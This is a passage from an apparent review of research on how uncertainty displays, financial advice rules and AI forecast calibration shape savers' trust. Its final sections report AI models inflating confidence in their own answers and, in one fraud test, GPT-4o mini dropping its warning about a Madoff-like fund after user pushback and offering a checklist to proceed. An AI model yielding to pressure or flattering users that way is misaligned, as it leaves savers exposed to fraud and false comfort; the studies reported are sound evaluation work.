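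Villavicencio and colleagues tested numerical displays of uncertainty. They gave 192 people with no medical background eight difficult medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading on each word, darker where the model was less certain. Everyone could follow links or search the web before answering.

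| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Shading on each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

A helpful display would make the difference in the last column larger, but none of the three clearly did. The single score seems to have made it smaller, although the researchers found no statistically significant change in how well any group told right answers from wrong ones. Shading each word significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, which is the opposite of what a developer would want from a warning. None of the displays made people's final answers significantly more accurate.

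People who saw a score for each reasoning step also clicked fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because the detailed display made them feel that the answer had already been checked. An assistant that attached a confidence score to every line of a retirement plan might likewise discourage the user from checking the pension rules.

These results apply to the kind of scores the model produced, which the researchers did not select for quality. Some participants noticed that the stated certainty often didn't match the quality of the answer. People can't use scores to tell right answers from wrong ones unless right answers tend to get higher scores. Better calibrated scores might have helped. Easier questions might have helped too, since even people who checked carefully often got these wrong.

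A more promising approach is to give users reasons both to accept an answer and to doubt it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates AI answers to hard exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

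People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation that argued for the answer raised those rates to 75% and about 58%. When the explanation gave arguments for and against the answer, people accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, both improvements over seeing only the answers. But each group had only 25 people, who together judged about 100 wrong answers, so differences of six or seven points could be due to chance.

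An assistant could easily apply the same idea to a saver's question. If it expects the saver's fund to be worth more in a year, it could give the odds and the main reasons the fund might be worth less. If it explained only why a gain was likely, the saver might find the forecast more convincing whether or not it was well founded.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about AI in general rather than about a particular answer. It compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a set of cards describing specific risks of AI models. Some of the 500 participants saw cards about health risks, others cards about general risks, and some in each group also read about how the models work. Everyone then viewed the same five sample conversations about health.

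The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. The cards did not make people significantly more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people relied less on wrong answers than on right ones, so the lower trust could reflect better judgement or indiscriminate suspicion. The drop may have been an improvement for people who knew little about AI, because they trusted it more than anyone else in the group that saw only the disclaimer. Among people who knew more, those who saw the cards were more confident about when to use AI than those who saw only the disclaimer. Every group saw a warning, so the comparison does not show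 whether the one-line disclaimer has any effect.

Palod and colleagues cite earlier work by Bo and colleagues, in which several interventions reduced excessive reliance on AI advice but did not make reliance more appropriate. Of the experiments described here that separately measured whether people accepted right and wrong answers, only the small one that presented arguments for and against found signs of improvement in both.

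### From quizzes, health and quarrels to money

Researchers can mark answers to quiz and medical questions immediately, but a single outcome can't show whether a saver was right to rely on a market forecast. An experiment about markets would have to compare how much people rely on well-founded odds and on careless ones. It could also check whether people stake more on an 89% chance than on a 54% chance. Until someone runs such an experiment, the quiz results are mainly a reason for developers not to assume that a confidence score will improve users' decisions about money.

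People answering quiz questions also have little reason to hope for a particular answer. People who ask whether they were right in a quarrel often hope to hear that they were, so Cheng and colleagues' work is a better guide to how savers might reward comforting replies. However, a falling balance could show that an AI was wrong to promise a recovery by a particular date, whereas its verdict on a quarrel may never be clearly tested. Savers may therefore be less loyal to an assistant that made such a promise.

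Health questions resemble money questions most closely in what is at stake. The user may be frightened and unable to check the answer, and following it could seriously harm them. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the cards made AI less attractive relative to traditional web search for medical questions, but people still preferred AI for emotional companionship.

A user who says "Tell me it will come back" is asking for comfort as well as information. If savers react as the health participants did, a general warning might make them doubt the assistant's figures without making them less likely to return for comfort. They could then ignore sound arithmetic about their cash reserves and still feel better after an empty promise. A warning about the forecast alone, such as "there's about a one-in-three chance the fund will be lower in a year", does not cast doubt on the arithmetic.

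Even the experiments about money involved little fear. Greubel and colleagues' participants earned £4.46 on average, including a fixed £2.50 fee, and Takayanagi and colleagues' participants acted out someone else's preferences.

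## Field evidence from human advisers and regulated forecasts

Human advisers dealt with frightened savers long before chatbots did, and their clients had real savings at stake. Regulators have also had to decide how firmly firms may state forecasts to the public. The evidence from both comes from real markets, which laboratory studies can only imitate, but it is often hard to separate the possible causes of what happened.

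### Whether advisers correct their clients

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors posing as ordinary clients to financial advisers to find out how advisers treat clients' mistakes. Some of the portfolios they presented contained a mistake that benefited the adviser financially, such as chasing returns (moving money into whatever has recently done well). Others ran against the adviser's interests, such as a portfolio of index funds with very low fees.

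The advisers tended to encourage returns-chasing, and they tended to push actively managed funds with higher fees even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio of index funds. An adviser who only wanted to please would have approved of both strategies, while one who only wanted to be accurate would have questioned only the returns-chasing.

The advisers tended to agree or disagree with clients depending on which paid. Someone checking an AI assistant only for flattery would miss profitable disagreement, which resembles the behaviour of the chatbot that Greubel and colleagues secretly told to promote a fund.

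Schoar later told Congress that she had doubted the market would correct this by itself because many advisers depend on the fees their customers generate. If customers know little about finance, honest advisers may struggle to compete with rivals who make exaggerated claims about their products.

The audit is better evidence about working advisers than any experiment with students, because a laboratory can't easily reproduce an adviser's career, income and habits. But the researchers varied the client's portfolio, not the adviser's pay, so the audit can't show why an adviser recommends an expensive fund. The adviser may want the fee, sincerely believe in the fund, or assume that a client who came for advice expects to leave with something new. The audit also did not measure how confidently the advisers forecast returns, or how often real clients follow such advice.

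A general assistant that earns no commission has less reason to push an expensive fund, but it could still approve of returns-chasing to please the user.

### What clients say they value

Vanguard, a fund company that sells both human and digital advice, has tried to measure what clients get from advice besides returns. Its *The emotional and time value of advice* defines emotional value as financial peace of mind and cites the "Money Doctors" theory that clients pay partly for relief from anxiety. *Digital or not, client wellbeing boosted by advice* (Arkinstall, 2025) describes a survey of more than 12,400 of Vanguard's advised clients in the United States, who reported lower stress and more confidence whether the advice came from a person or from software.

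The sample is large, but everyone in it had chosen advice from Vanguard, and clients who found the advice useless had presumably left. People who can afford an adviser may also have had fewer money worries to begin with. The survey therefore shows that many clients credit advice with calming them, but it is much weaker evidence of how much calmer the advice made them.

Clients seem to want competence as well as comfort. In a Morningstar survey described in InvestmentNews' *Being an emotional support advisor* (2024), one group of investors ranked expert management of their investments as the most valuable thing an adviser provides, with feeling more secure about their financial future only slightly behind. The Pension Research Council's *The Future of Financial Advice* likewise puts professional expertise first, including the ability to explain complex ideas.

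It is less clear whether software can supply the comfort. Paulo Costa, a behavioural economist at Vanguard, told Baxter in *Robo-advisers 'disrupting' self-directed client segment* that the emotional side of advice was still "completely" human. SMS Magazine's *Emotional value in human advisers* reports a Vanguard survey of 1,158 US investors, in which 93% of those with a human adviser said they would not consider a digital one, even if they had to leave their current adviser. Among those with digital advice, 88% said they would consider a human adviser in future.

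These results are somewhat at odds with the finding that digital clients also felt less stressed. Perhaps software can calm people who chose it even if they would have preferred a human adviser. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion*, set out to separate the preferences and beliefs behind distrust of robo-advisers, which are programs that manage a portfolio automatically. A client who believes the software performs badly might change their mind after seeing a good record, but one who prefers dealing with a person might not. Conversational assistants could weaken either objection because they can discuss a client's parents or a sleepless night, which a robo-adviser usually can't.

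The surveys show that clients want peace of mind, but not that they want false certainty. Clients could give the same answers whether their adviser reassured them about the plan or promised a recovery.

### Messages during market falls

An investment company could fairly easily test whether reassurance reduces selling when the market falls. It could send a reassuring message to a randomly chosen half of its clients and then compare how much each half sold. It would have to count sales and not just log-ins, because a message that says "don't worry" may bring people back to look at their losses, and the company could mistake those log-ins for success.

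Good evidence of this kind is scarce, though banks can run such trials. *How am I doing financially compared to expectations?* (2022) reports a trial with 4,782 clients of an Estonian bank. Researchers measured the clients' usual behaviour for a month, then sent them personalised newsletters for three months, praising some clients and scolding others. But the trial concerned saving and investing in general, and the newsletters were not sent in response to a market fall.

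The clearest result on panic selling comes from a laboratory experiment that did not rely on a message. In *Nudging against panic selling*, Zokaei Ashtiani, Rieger and Stutz studied 219 university students and let some of them help choose the risky investments in their portfolios, from a menu that kept the portfolios reasonably diversified. People tend to value things more when they have helped to make them, and these students were significantly less likely than the others to sell after a crash.

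This is encouraging because it calmed people without telling them anything false about the market. But it would presumably also discourage a sale that made sense. The saver who needs $30,000 next spring, for example, may be right to sell that much now.

Records from real crashes, by contrast, show how investors behave when they fear losing their own money. The American College's *How to Apply the Psychology of Investor Behavior* draws on a nationally representative sample of older Americans when markets fell in 2020, and argues that a retiree's reaction to a crash can be more dangerous than the crash. But nobody assigned these investors to advisers at random, and calm people may be more likely both to keep an adviser and to hold their stocks. If advised clients sold less, that alone would not show that the adviser had calmed them.

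It is also hard to tell which sales were mistakes. Selling protects investors if prices keep falling, but many sellers then wait too long to buy back. In hindsight, selling Japanese stocks in early 1990 looks wise, while selling American stocks in March 2020 does not. A useful trial would record when each client needed the money as well as whether they sold.

Developers of AI assistants don't yet have good field evidence that a soothing message reduces selling, or that it only increases log-ins without reducing selling.

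### The EU's performance scenarios

Since January 2018, EU law has required firms that sell packaged investment products to ordinary investors to provide a short document of key information. These products include structured products and insurance policies with an investment element. The document must show what the investor might get back in favourable, moderate and unfavourable scenarios, and in a more severe stress scenario.

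For a typical product with a price history, firms originally took about five years of past returns, calculated their average and how much they varied, and projected both forward. The unfavourable, moderate and favourable figures were the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the resulting forecast distribution. The unfavourable and favourable figures therefore formed an 80% range, although the standard wording for investors did not include that probability.

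The weakness was that the projections relied on only five years of returns. For a fund as variable as the saver's, the average annual return over five years has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 2 points over 81 years. Five good years could therefore raise the whole projection. Many of the first documents used returns from 2013 to 2017, a period that excluded the 2008 crash and in which stocks mostly rose.

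To see how much this matters in the simple model, suppose the saver's fund has a true average growth rate of 7% a year but has averaged 15%, one standard error higher, over the past five years. The table leaves out costs and the regulation's smaller statistical adjustments.

| Value of $100,000 after five years | Using the recent 15% | Using the true 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable (10th percentile) | $126,000 | $85,000 |
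| Moderate (median) | $212,000 | $142,000 |

The "unfavourable" scenario shows a gain of 26%. The saver would assume that only bad luck could produce anything worse, but the fund would end below $126,000 about 39% of the time. The arithmetic is right and the display includes a range, but the forecast is badly overconfident because it leaves out uncertainty about the estimate.

Projecting from recent returns also gives overly optimistic forecasts when investors are already most hopeful. After a crash, the same method would give gloomy projections just when nervous investors were thinking of selling. An assistant could easily repeat the mistake by projecting a user's retirement savings from the last five years of returns in a linked account.

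Within weeks of the launch, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) acknowledged that some scenarios might look too optimistic and let firms add an explanation. The EU changed the method for most funds from January 2023. The three main scenarios now use the worst, median and best results an investor would have had over the recommended holding period, based on at least the past ten years. The standard text explains where the figures come from and warns that markets could develop very differently.

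This is easier to understand and includes more history. But ten years contain only two separate five-year periods, and a decade without a long fall will still produce a mild "unfavourable" result. The labels have also changed meaning. "Unfavourable" used to mean a one-in-ten outcome under the model but now means the worst outcome in the sample, which has no fixed probability.

After leaving the EU, the UK dropped the scenarios instead. Since January 2023, firms there have had to describe in words what could affect a product's returns. The FCA's rules for a replacement document, completed in December 2025, rely on past performance rather than projected scenarios. Removing the numbers prevents firms from publishing a false range, but investors must then guess how large the risk is, as did people who read only a vague statement in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues.

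### US limits on projected returns

Rule 2210 of FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, generally prohibits brokers from predicting performance to the public or implying that past performance will recur. It also forbids any "exaggerated or unwarranted claim, opinion or forecast". Mayer Brown's *FINRA proposes amendments to communications rule to permit use of projections* (2026) explains that the ban on predictions is meant to protect investors who may not be able to understand a projection's risks and limitations.

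Investment advisers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, follow a different rule. They may show projected and targeted returns in writing, subject to restrictions, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026). A saver could therefore see a target from one of these advisers that another kind of professional could not put in writing.

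In February 2026, FINRA proposed to narrow this difference with an exception for projections that are "carefully derived from a sound basis" (FINRA, 2026). The first version of the proposal did not allow these projections in material for a mass retail audience (Mondaq, *Take Two*). FINRA loosened the proposal after criticism from the industry. It also added a requirement to keep records showing the source of each projection (FindKnowDo, *FINRA Amends Its Proposal to Allow Projected Performance in Communications*, 2026).

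The SEC approved the change on 15 October 2026. An investment commentator calls it "half right and half sloppy" in *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing* (Gayed, 2026), because FINRA had dropped three explicit safeguards before the approval. A securities lawyer warned in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) that the rules for brokers and advisers are still not identical.

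A ban on projections rules out honest ranges along with false promises. The new exception allows both a full forecast and a bare target, which can leave very different impressions. In the simple model, a fund that set its target at its true average of 7% a year would miss it over ten years half the time, and one time in five it would earn less than about 2.2% a year. Requiring a sound basis for the 7% does not by itself ensure that investors learn these odds.

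Only later evidence can settle whether the change makes investors more or less realistic, and market movements will make that evidence hard to interpret. If brokers begin to publish targets during a long market rise, the targets may look accurate and the customers may look satisfied for reasons unrelated to the rule.

### Warnings about past performance

Both systems also rely on warnings. The best known is that past performance does not guarantee future results. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha tested the American version in *Worthless Warnings?* (2010), an experiment with mutual fund advertisements. The required warning did not make people less willing to invest in a fund with high past returns, or lower the returns they expected from it. A stronger warning that high returns generally do not persist worked much better.

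Almost everyone knows that returns are not guaranteed, but a reader can accept this and still think that a winning fund will probably keep winning. The stronger warning contradicts that belief. An assistant that writes "past performance is no guarantee" beneath a hopeful forecast probably achieves as little as the advertisements did. It would do better to write that last year's gain is almost no help in predicting next year's.

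The experiment could isolate the effect of the wording, which sales figures could not do because every fund has to print the warning and investors put money into recent winners for many reasons.

### When a chatbot counts as an adviser

In the UK, whether an AI assistant's financial help is regulated depends on what the assistant does and whether it does so as a business. Regulated advice generally means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, while guidance gives information or narrows the options. The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

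The lawyer Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's conclusion about general-purpose AI deserves serious scrutiny, but grants that there are real legal complications. The charity Citizens Advice reports in its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* that more people are trusting such tools for financial advice and that the advice can lack nuance.

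Mills (2026) argues in *The Mills Review*, a report commissioned by the FCA's board, that the difficulty arises when an AI makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision. At that stage, a general assistant can give personalised recommendations that work much like regulated advice, without the same obligations. Regulated firms must follow the Consumer Duty, a set of rules requiring them to communicate in a way that lets customers make properly informed decisions, and they complain that they can't offer similar personal support. Mills recommended that the FCA examine the regulatory boundary within three to six months of the report's publication in July 2026.

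Because of this boundary, a developer that wanted to stay clear of the rules might prefer that its assistant give a worried saver vague comfort rather than a tested plan. "The market will come back" is a false promise, but it does not look like regulated advice because it recommends nothing. "You need $30,000 next spring, so sell that much of this fund now" is far more useful, but it comes much closer to regulated advice.

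On 19 October 2026, the FCA's Jessica Rusu asked AI providers to use "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to explain the limits of financial information and advice (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). The FCA set no deadline.

The FCA's own survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them suggests what such a disclaimer should contain. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 73% already knew that AI can give inaccurate information, yet 38% thought it fine to base an investment decision on AI alone, so at least 11% held both views. Another reminder that AI makes mistakes would only repeat what most of them knew. But 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected compensation if it went wrong. Even a disclaimer that corrected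 those beliefs would not show how uncertain a particular forecast was.

EU law also defines investment advice as a personal recommendation, meaning one that suggests a transaction in a financial instrument to a client, either as suitable for that person or after considering their circumstances. A firm that does this professionally needs authorisation and must assess suitability, whether or not it uses AI. General information about markets falls outside the definition, but an assistant that recommends a particular fund after reading a user's finances is much harder to classify. In March 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority warned investors that public AI tools can give wrong or outdated answers and that their providers may not be authorised or supervised.

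In the United States, an investment adviser is someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The law exempts genuine publishers, and in 1985 the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters because they did not tailor their advice to individual readers. An assistant that discusses a subscriber's own linked accounts is not much like those newsletters, but the statute has no separate test for software, and whether such an assistant counts as an adviser remains unsettled. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to remove conflicts of interest from technology that steers investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

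A company that counts as a broker or adviser has to follow the limits on projections and misleading claims. If a general assistant falls outside those categories, laws against deceptive business practices may still apply, but no financial rule requires it to give a range with a forecast or explain what the range leaves out.

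## Tests of how well calibrated AI market forecasts are

If a rule required an assistant to give ranges, they would help savers only if they contained the actual outcome about as often as the assistant said they would. Researchers can test this for any forecaster, human or AI, who gives enough ranges.

### How to test a range

The tester collects many 80% ranges, waits for the outcomes and calculates the share that fall inside their ranges. This share, called the *coverage*, should be close to 80%.

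Small samples can mislead. With 25 independent forecasts, the coverage of a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so a result of 64% would not be very surprising. With 1,000 forecasts, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, though it is larger if the stocks being forecast move together.

A model can also easily achieve the right coverage with useless ranges. If it gave "$0 to $10 million" for the saver's fund four times out of five, and an absurdly narrow range the fifth time, it would have 80% coverage. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) therefore also uses the Winkler interval score, a proper scoring rule for ranges. The penalty is the width of the range plus, when the outcome falls outside it, the size of the miss multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability left outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so the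 size of the miss is multiplied by ten.

The saver's range of $85,000 to $135,000 gets a penalty of 50,000 points if the fund ends inside it and 100,000 if the fund ends at $80,000. A narrower range of $100,000 to $120,000 would get a penalty of only 20,000 if the fund ended inside it, but 220,000 if the fund ended at $80,000. Qin and Andriushchenko apply the score to logarithms so that large quantities don't dominate. On that scale, halving the width of the correct 80% range in the simple model raises the expected penalty by 26%, and doubling the width raises it by 47%.

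### Finance executives and GPT-4o

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used ten years of quarterly surveys in which US finance executives forecast the S&P 500's return over the next year. The executives gave their expected return, a low figure with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would be worse, and a high figure with a 1-in-10 chance that it would be better. Only 36.3% of the 13,346 ranges contained the actual return. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, whereas the middle 80% of historical one-year returns spanned 42.2 points.

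Boutros, Bendavid and colleagues, in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed the survey for longer and found no systematic bias in the executives' central forecasts. Benefits Canada reports that the executives' ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.5%, when the true figure over the period was 17.1%. Ranges that narrow would hold about a third of outcomes, and the executives' ranges held roughly that share. Executives whose ranges missed gave much wider ones afterwards.

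Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked GPT-4o almost the same questions. They picked 100 months between 1926 and 2023 and 100 stocks for each month, gave the model up to ten years of monthly returns for each stock, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. The actual return fell within its 80% ranges 76.9% of the time.

That looks far better than the executives' record, but the tasks were different. The model forecast single stocks over one month and was given their past returns, while the executives forecast an index over a year with only a survey question to go on. A fairer comparison is with ranges that run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the same past returns, which take no judgement to produce. Those ranges held 79.0% of outcomes, so GPT-4o did slightly worse than it would have done by using them as its forecasts.

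Its central forecasts were worse. They averaged 2.2% a month, although the stocks had averaged 1.4% in the data it saw and went on to return 1.1%. Fewer than one forecast in 200 was negative. This optimism barely affected the coverage test, because an error of 1.1 points is small compared with ranges that averaged 23.4 points wide. But if a model made the same error in every month of a ten-year forecast, the errors would add up to about 130 points of growth, more than twice the 57-point spread of the saver's fund. Good coverage over one month is therefore weak evidence that a retirement forecast is reliable.

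### Leaning on recent returns

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on nearly 1,300 past contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the following week. When given 12 weeks of returns, the model weighted the latest week more than ten times as heavily as the week before. The human players also favoured recent winners, but less strongly. Actual returns tended to reverse slightly, so the stocks the model ranked higher tended to do worse.

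GPT-4o could define this mistake, known as extrapolation bias, when asked. Telling it to act as a sophisticated hedge fund investor made almost no difference. It reported an average confidence of 73% in its rankings, but taking that confidence into account did not make them more accurate. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied on recent returns in much the same way when forecasting the direction of the S&P 500.

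An assistant with this bias would give its most pessimistic forecasts after a market fall, when frightened savers are most likely to sell, and its most optimistic ones after a boom. The EU's original performance scenarios had the same bias.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found the bias in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and largely removed it. Before fine-tuning, each extra percentage point that a stock had gained last month raised the model's forecast for next month by 0.39 points. For a few hundred dollars, they trained the model further on examples from 2001 to 2011 that paired a stock's past returns with what happened next. When they then tested it on returns from 2016 to 2024, each extra point last month lowered the forecast by 0.12 points.

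This is good evidence that developers can remove the bias, but the training covered only a central forecast, not a range, so it doesn't show that the model learned how uncertain to be. The largest models may also need less correction. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper that tested several model families, reports that advanced large models often answer rationally when a task concerns beliefs rather than preferences.

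### When a model may remember the outcome

A model can do well on past returns because they were in its training data. If someone asks it today to forecast the S&P 500 from March 2020, it may recall the rebound. Suppose a model has memorized a quarter of the outcomes in a test, and its forecast ranges contain 60% of the rest. The test will show 70% coverage, but people who ask about the future will get 60%.

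Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing names and dates and supplying only numbers, as did Gao and colleagues. That should work well for an obscure company, but a famous index is easier to recognise. The S&P 500 lost more than a fifth of its value in October 1987, and a model might identify the whole series from that one month. In the stock contests, memory probably didn't help GPT-4o much, since its rankings were wrong more often than random rankings would be.

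Fine-tuning and testing a model on separate years does not solve the problem either. Gao and colleagues did this, but their test period ended before Alibaba released Qwen3, the model they used, so its original training data could have included those returns.

Asking a model about events after its training ended reduces the risk that it remembers the outcomes. Qin and Andriushchenko used questions settled between September 2025 and January 2026, and only models with a documented knowledge cutoff before that period. Collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answer is safer still. But waiting thirty years to check whether retirement forecasts were calibrated is impractical, so tests of long-range forecasts have to use past events, which the model may remember.

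### Ranges from newer models

Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The models could search a collection of news articles first. No model's ranges contained the correct answer 90% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, GPT-5.4 had 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company. The models gave wider ranges when their estimates were worse, but not wide enough.

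Models did worst when the answer was a large number. Most had coverage above 80% for answers between 1 and 10, but below 65% for answers over 100,000. An assistant might therefore do better by forecasting a percentage return and converting it into dollars, although the questions with large answers may also have been harder in other ways.

Other tests found bigger gaps. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), 95% ranges contained between 9% and 44% of the true values, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. More reasoning made the ranges wider relative to the estimates but didn't significantly improve coverage. The overconfidence was regular enough that a statistical correction based on the models' earlier errors brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. *CausalDS* (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, on estimating cause and effect from data, and its 95% ranges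 contained 46% of the true values.

Probabilities for yes-or-no events showed the same fault. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested several models on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an average gap of 12 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. The gap for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning was 39.5 points. Even Claude's Brier score was only about 6% better than the score from always giving the base rate.

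None of these newer tests focused on market returns, where an assistant has an advantage. It can look up how much a fund's returns have varied and calculate a range, but it has to judge the uncertainty about a silver shortage itself. In the test by Chen and colleagues, ranges based on percentiles of past returns came within about a percentage point of the right coverage. An assistant that calculates its range will probably do better than one that guesses on a one-month question. For a ten-year question, it also has to widen the range to allow for doubt about the average return.

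### Asking a model how sure it is

A user who distrusts a forecast may ask the assistant, "How sure are you?" In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that a model's stated confidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. They showed six open models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, each with a proposed answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The same answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

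The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". The difference ranged from under 3 points on either measure for the largest Llama model to 46 points on the verbal scale for one version of Qwen. The models judged all four options for each question, so the extra confidence applied to wrong answers as well as right ones.

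Presenting the answer as the user's made the models better calibrated without new training. A developer could do this out of the user's sight by showing the model a draft forecast as though someone else had written it. A saver could try something similar by pasting the forecast into a new chat. The result comes from fairly small models and questions with known answers, so it may not hold for a larger model's market forecasts.

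### When the advice departs from the odds

An AI model's advice may not follow from the odds it gives, even when those odds are well calibrated. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid $10 75% of the time, and a bad one 25% of the time. The models were not told which kind they had, but they saw the stock's result after every choice and then estimated the probability that it was good.

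If that probability is p, the stock pays $10 with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, so its expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars. This exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8. After one win, the correct value of p is 0.75 and the stock's expected payoff is $2.50, so the bond is better. After two wins in a row, p is 0.9 and the expected payoff is $4, so the stock is better.

The models' estimates stayed close to the correct probabilities, but the models picked the stock much more often than those estimates justified. They would have earned significantly more by acting on their estimates. Caution can't explain this gap, since a cautious investor would demand even better odds before choosing the stock over the bond. The gap remained when Zheng told the models to base the choice only on their stated probability.

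Before each choice, the models also saw a picture, which the instructions said was unrelated to the investment. Moving from the most negative pictures to the most positive raised the share of stock choices by 16.8 percentage points and left the probability estimates almost unchanged. Based on figures in Zheng's slides, the effect was about 24 points in the older models but only 3 points in the GPT-5.4 versions, so irrelevant pictures may have less influence as models improve.

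A saver's message often contains details like those pictures, such as a bad night's sleep or a neighbour who sold in time. Suppose an assistant put the chance of a loss at 35% however the saver wrote, but told savers who sounded desperate to sell and those who sounded cheerful to hold. A saver who saw only "sell" could not know that the advice wasn't based on the assistant's view of the market, and a tester who checked only the stated odds would find nothing wrong. If the reply gave the odds and explained how they led to the advice, such as "you need this money next spring, and there's a one-in-three chance it will have shrunk", the saver could at least judge whether the advice followed from the odds.

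### Predicting events and predicting prices

AI has become very good at forecasting in general. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Both teams forecast before the outcomes are known, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026.

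*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots' score was −0.26 by summer 2026, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI models with people who have outstanding forecasting records, using a different set of questions, and reached a similar conclusion.

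This skill does not carry over to forecasting next month's prices, because a price already reflects what investors expect. A bot can forecast Tesla's deliveries by gathering public information and weighing it sensibly, but to forecast Tesla's share price it has to know something that other investors have missed. Better forecasters tend to make prices harder to predict. If many investors used the same excellent bot and it expected a rise next month, they would buy today and the price would rise at once.

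Prediction markets show how hard it is to improve on a price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

Even a real forecasting advantage would change the saver's odds very little. If an AI could predict 1% of the variation in the fund's monthly returns, its well-calibrated probability of a gain would be between 50% and 58% in about two-thirds of months, compared with the 54% that anyone can get from the simple model.

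## Tests of what assistants tell worried or enthusiastic investors

Tests of the calibration of AI forecasts have mostly used neutrally worded questions. But savers often make clear which answer they want, and an assistant that gives sound odds in reply to a neutral question might answer a hopeful user differently. Researchers can test for this by describing the same investment twice and changing only what the user says about it.

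### Fraud warnings for enthusiastic investors

In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) tested seven models this way, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models assessed twelve imaginary investments. Three were ordinary low-risk funds, such as one tracking the S&P 500, and three were legitimate but risky, such as a fund of junk bonds. The other six were frauds or too suspicious to recommend. One claimed to earn 40% a year with almost no fluctuation. Another resembled Bernard Madoff's scheme and reported 12% a year for nine years without a loss, even in 2008.

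The user asked for an honest assessment in half of the 3,360 conversations, and in the other half called the investment exciting and said they were "already fairly keen" on it. GPT-4o graded each reply from 0 (no warning) to 5 (an unambiguous warning of fraud).

Users' enthusiasm did not weaken the warnings about the six suspicious investments. Warning scores averaged 4.64 when the user was enthusiastic and 4.57 when the user was neutral. This difference is too small to matter, and Powdthavee had predicted one in the opposite direction.

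Some models weakened their warnings when the user sent a second message in favor of investing, for example saying that a friend had done well from something similar. The warnings from GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, weakened by an average of 2.33 points. In one conversation it dropped its warning about the Madoff-like fund and offered a checklist for going ahead. Warnings from Meta's Llama 3.3 weakened by 0.79 points and those from GPT-4o by 0.52, while those from Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger.

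The models switched to recommending an investment they had previously declined to endorse in only 9 of 3,350 observations (0.27%). But an investor who gets a stern warning and then a checklist could easily conclude that the assistant now endorses the investment, and a count of reversals would not include that case.

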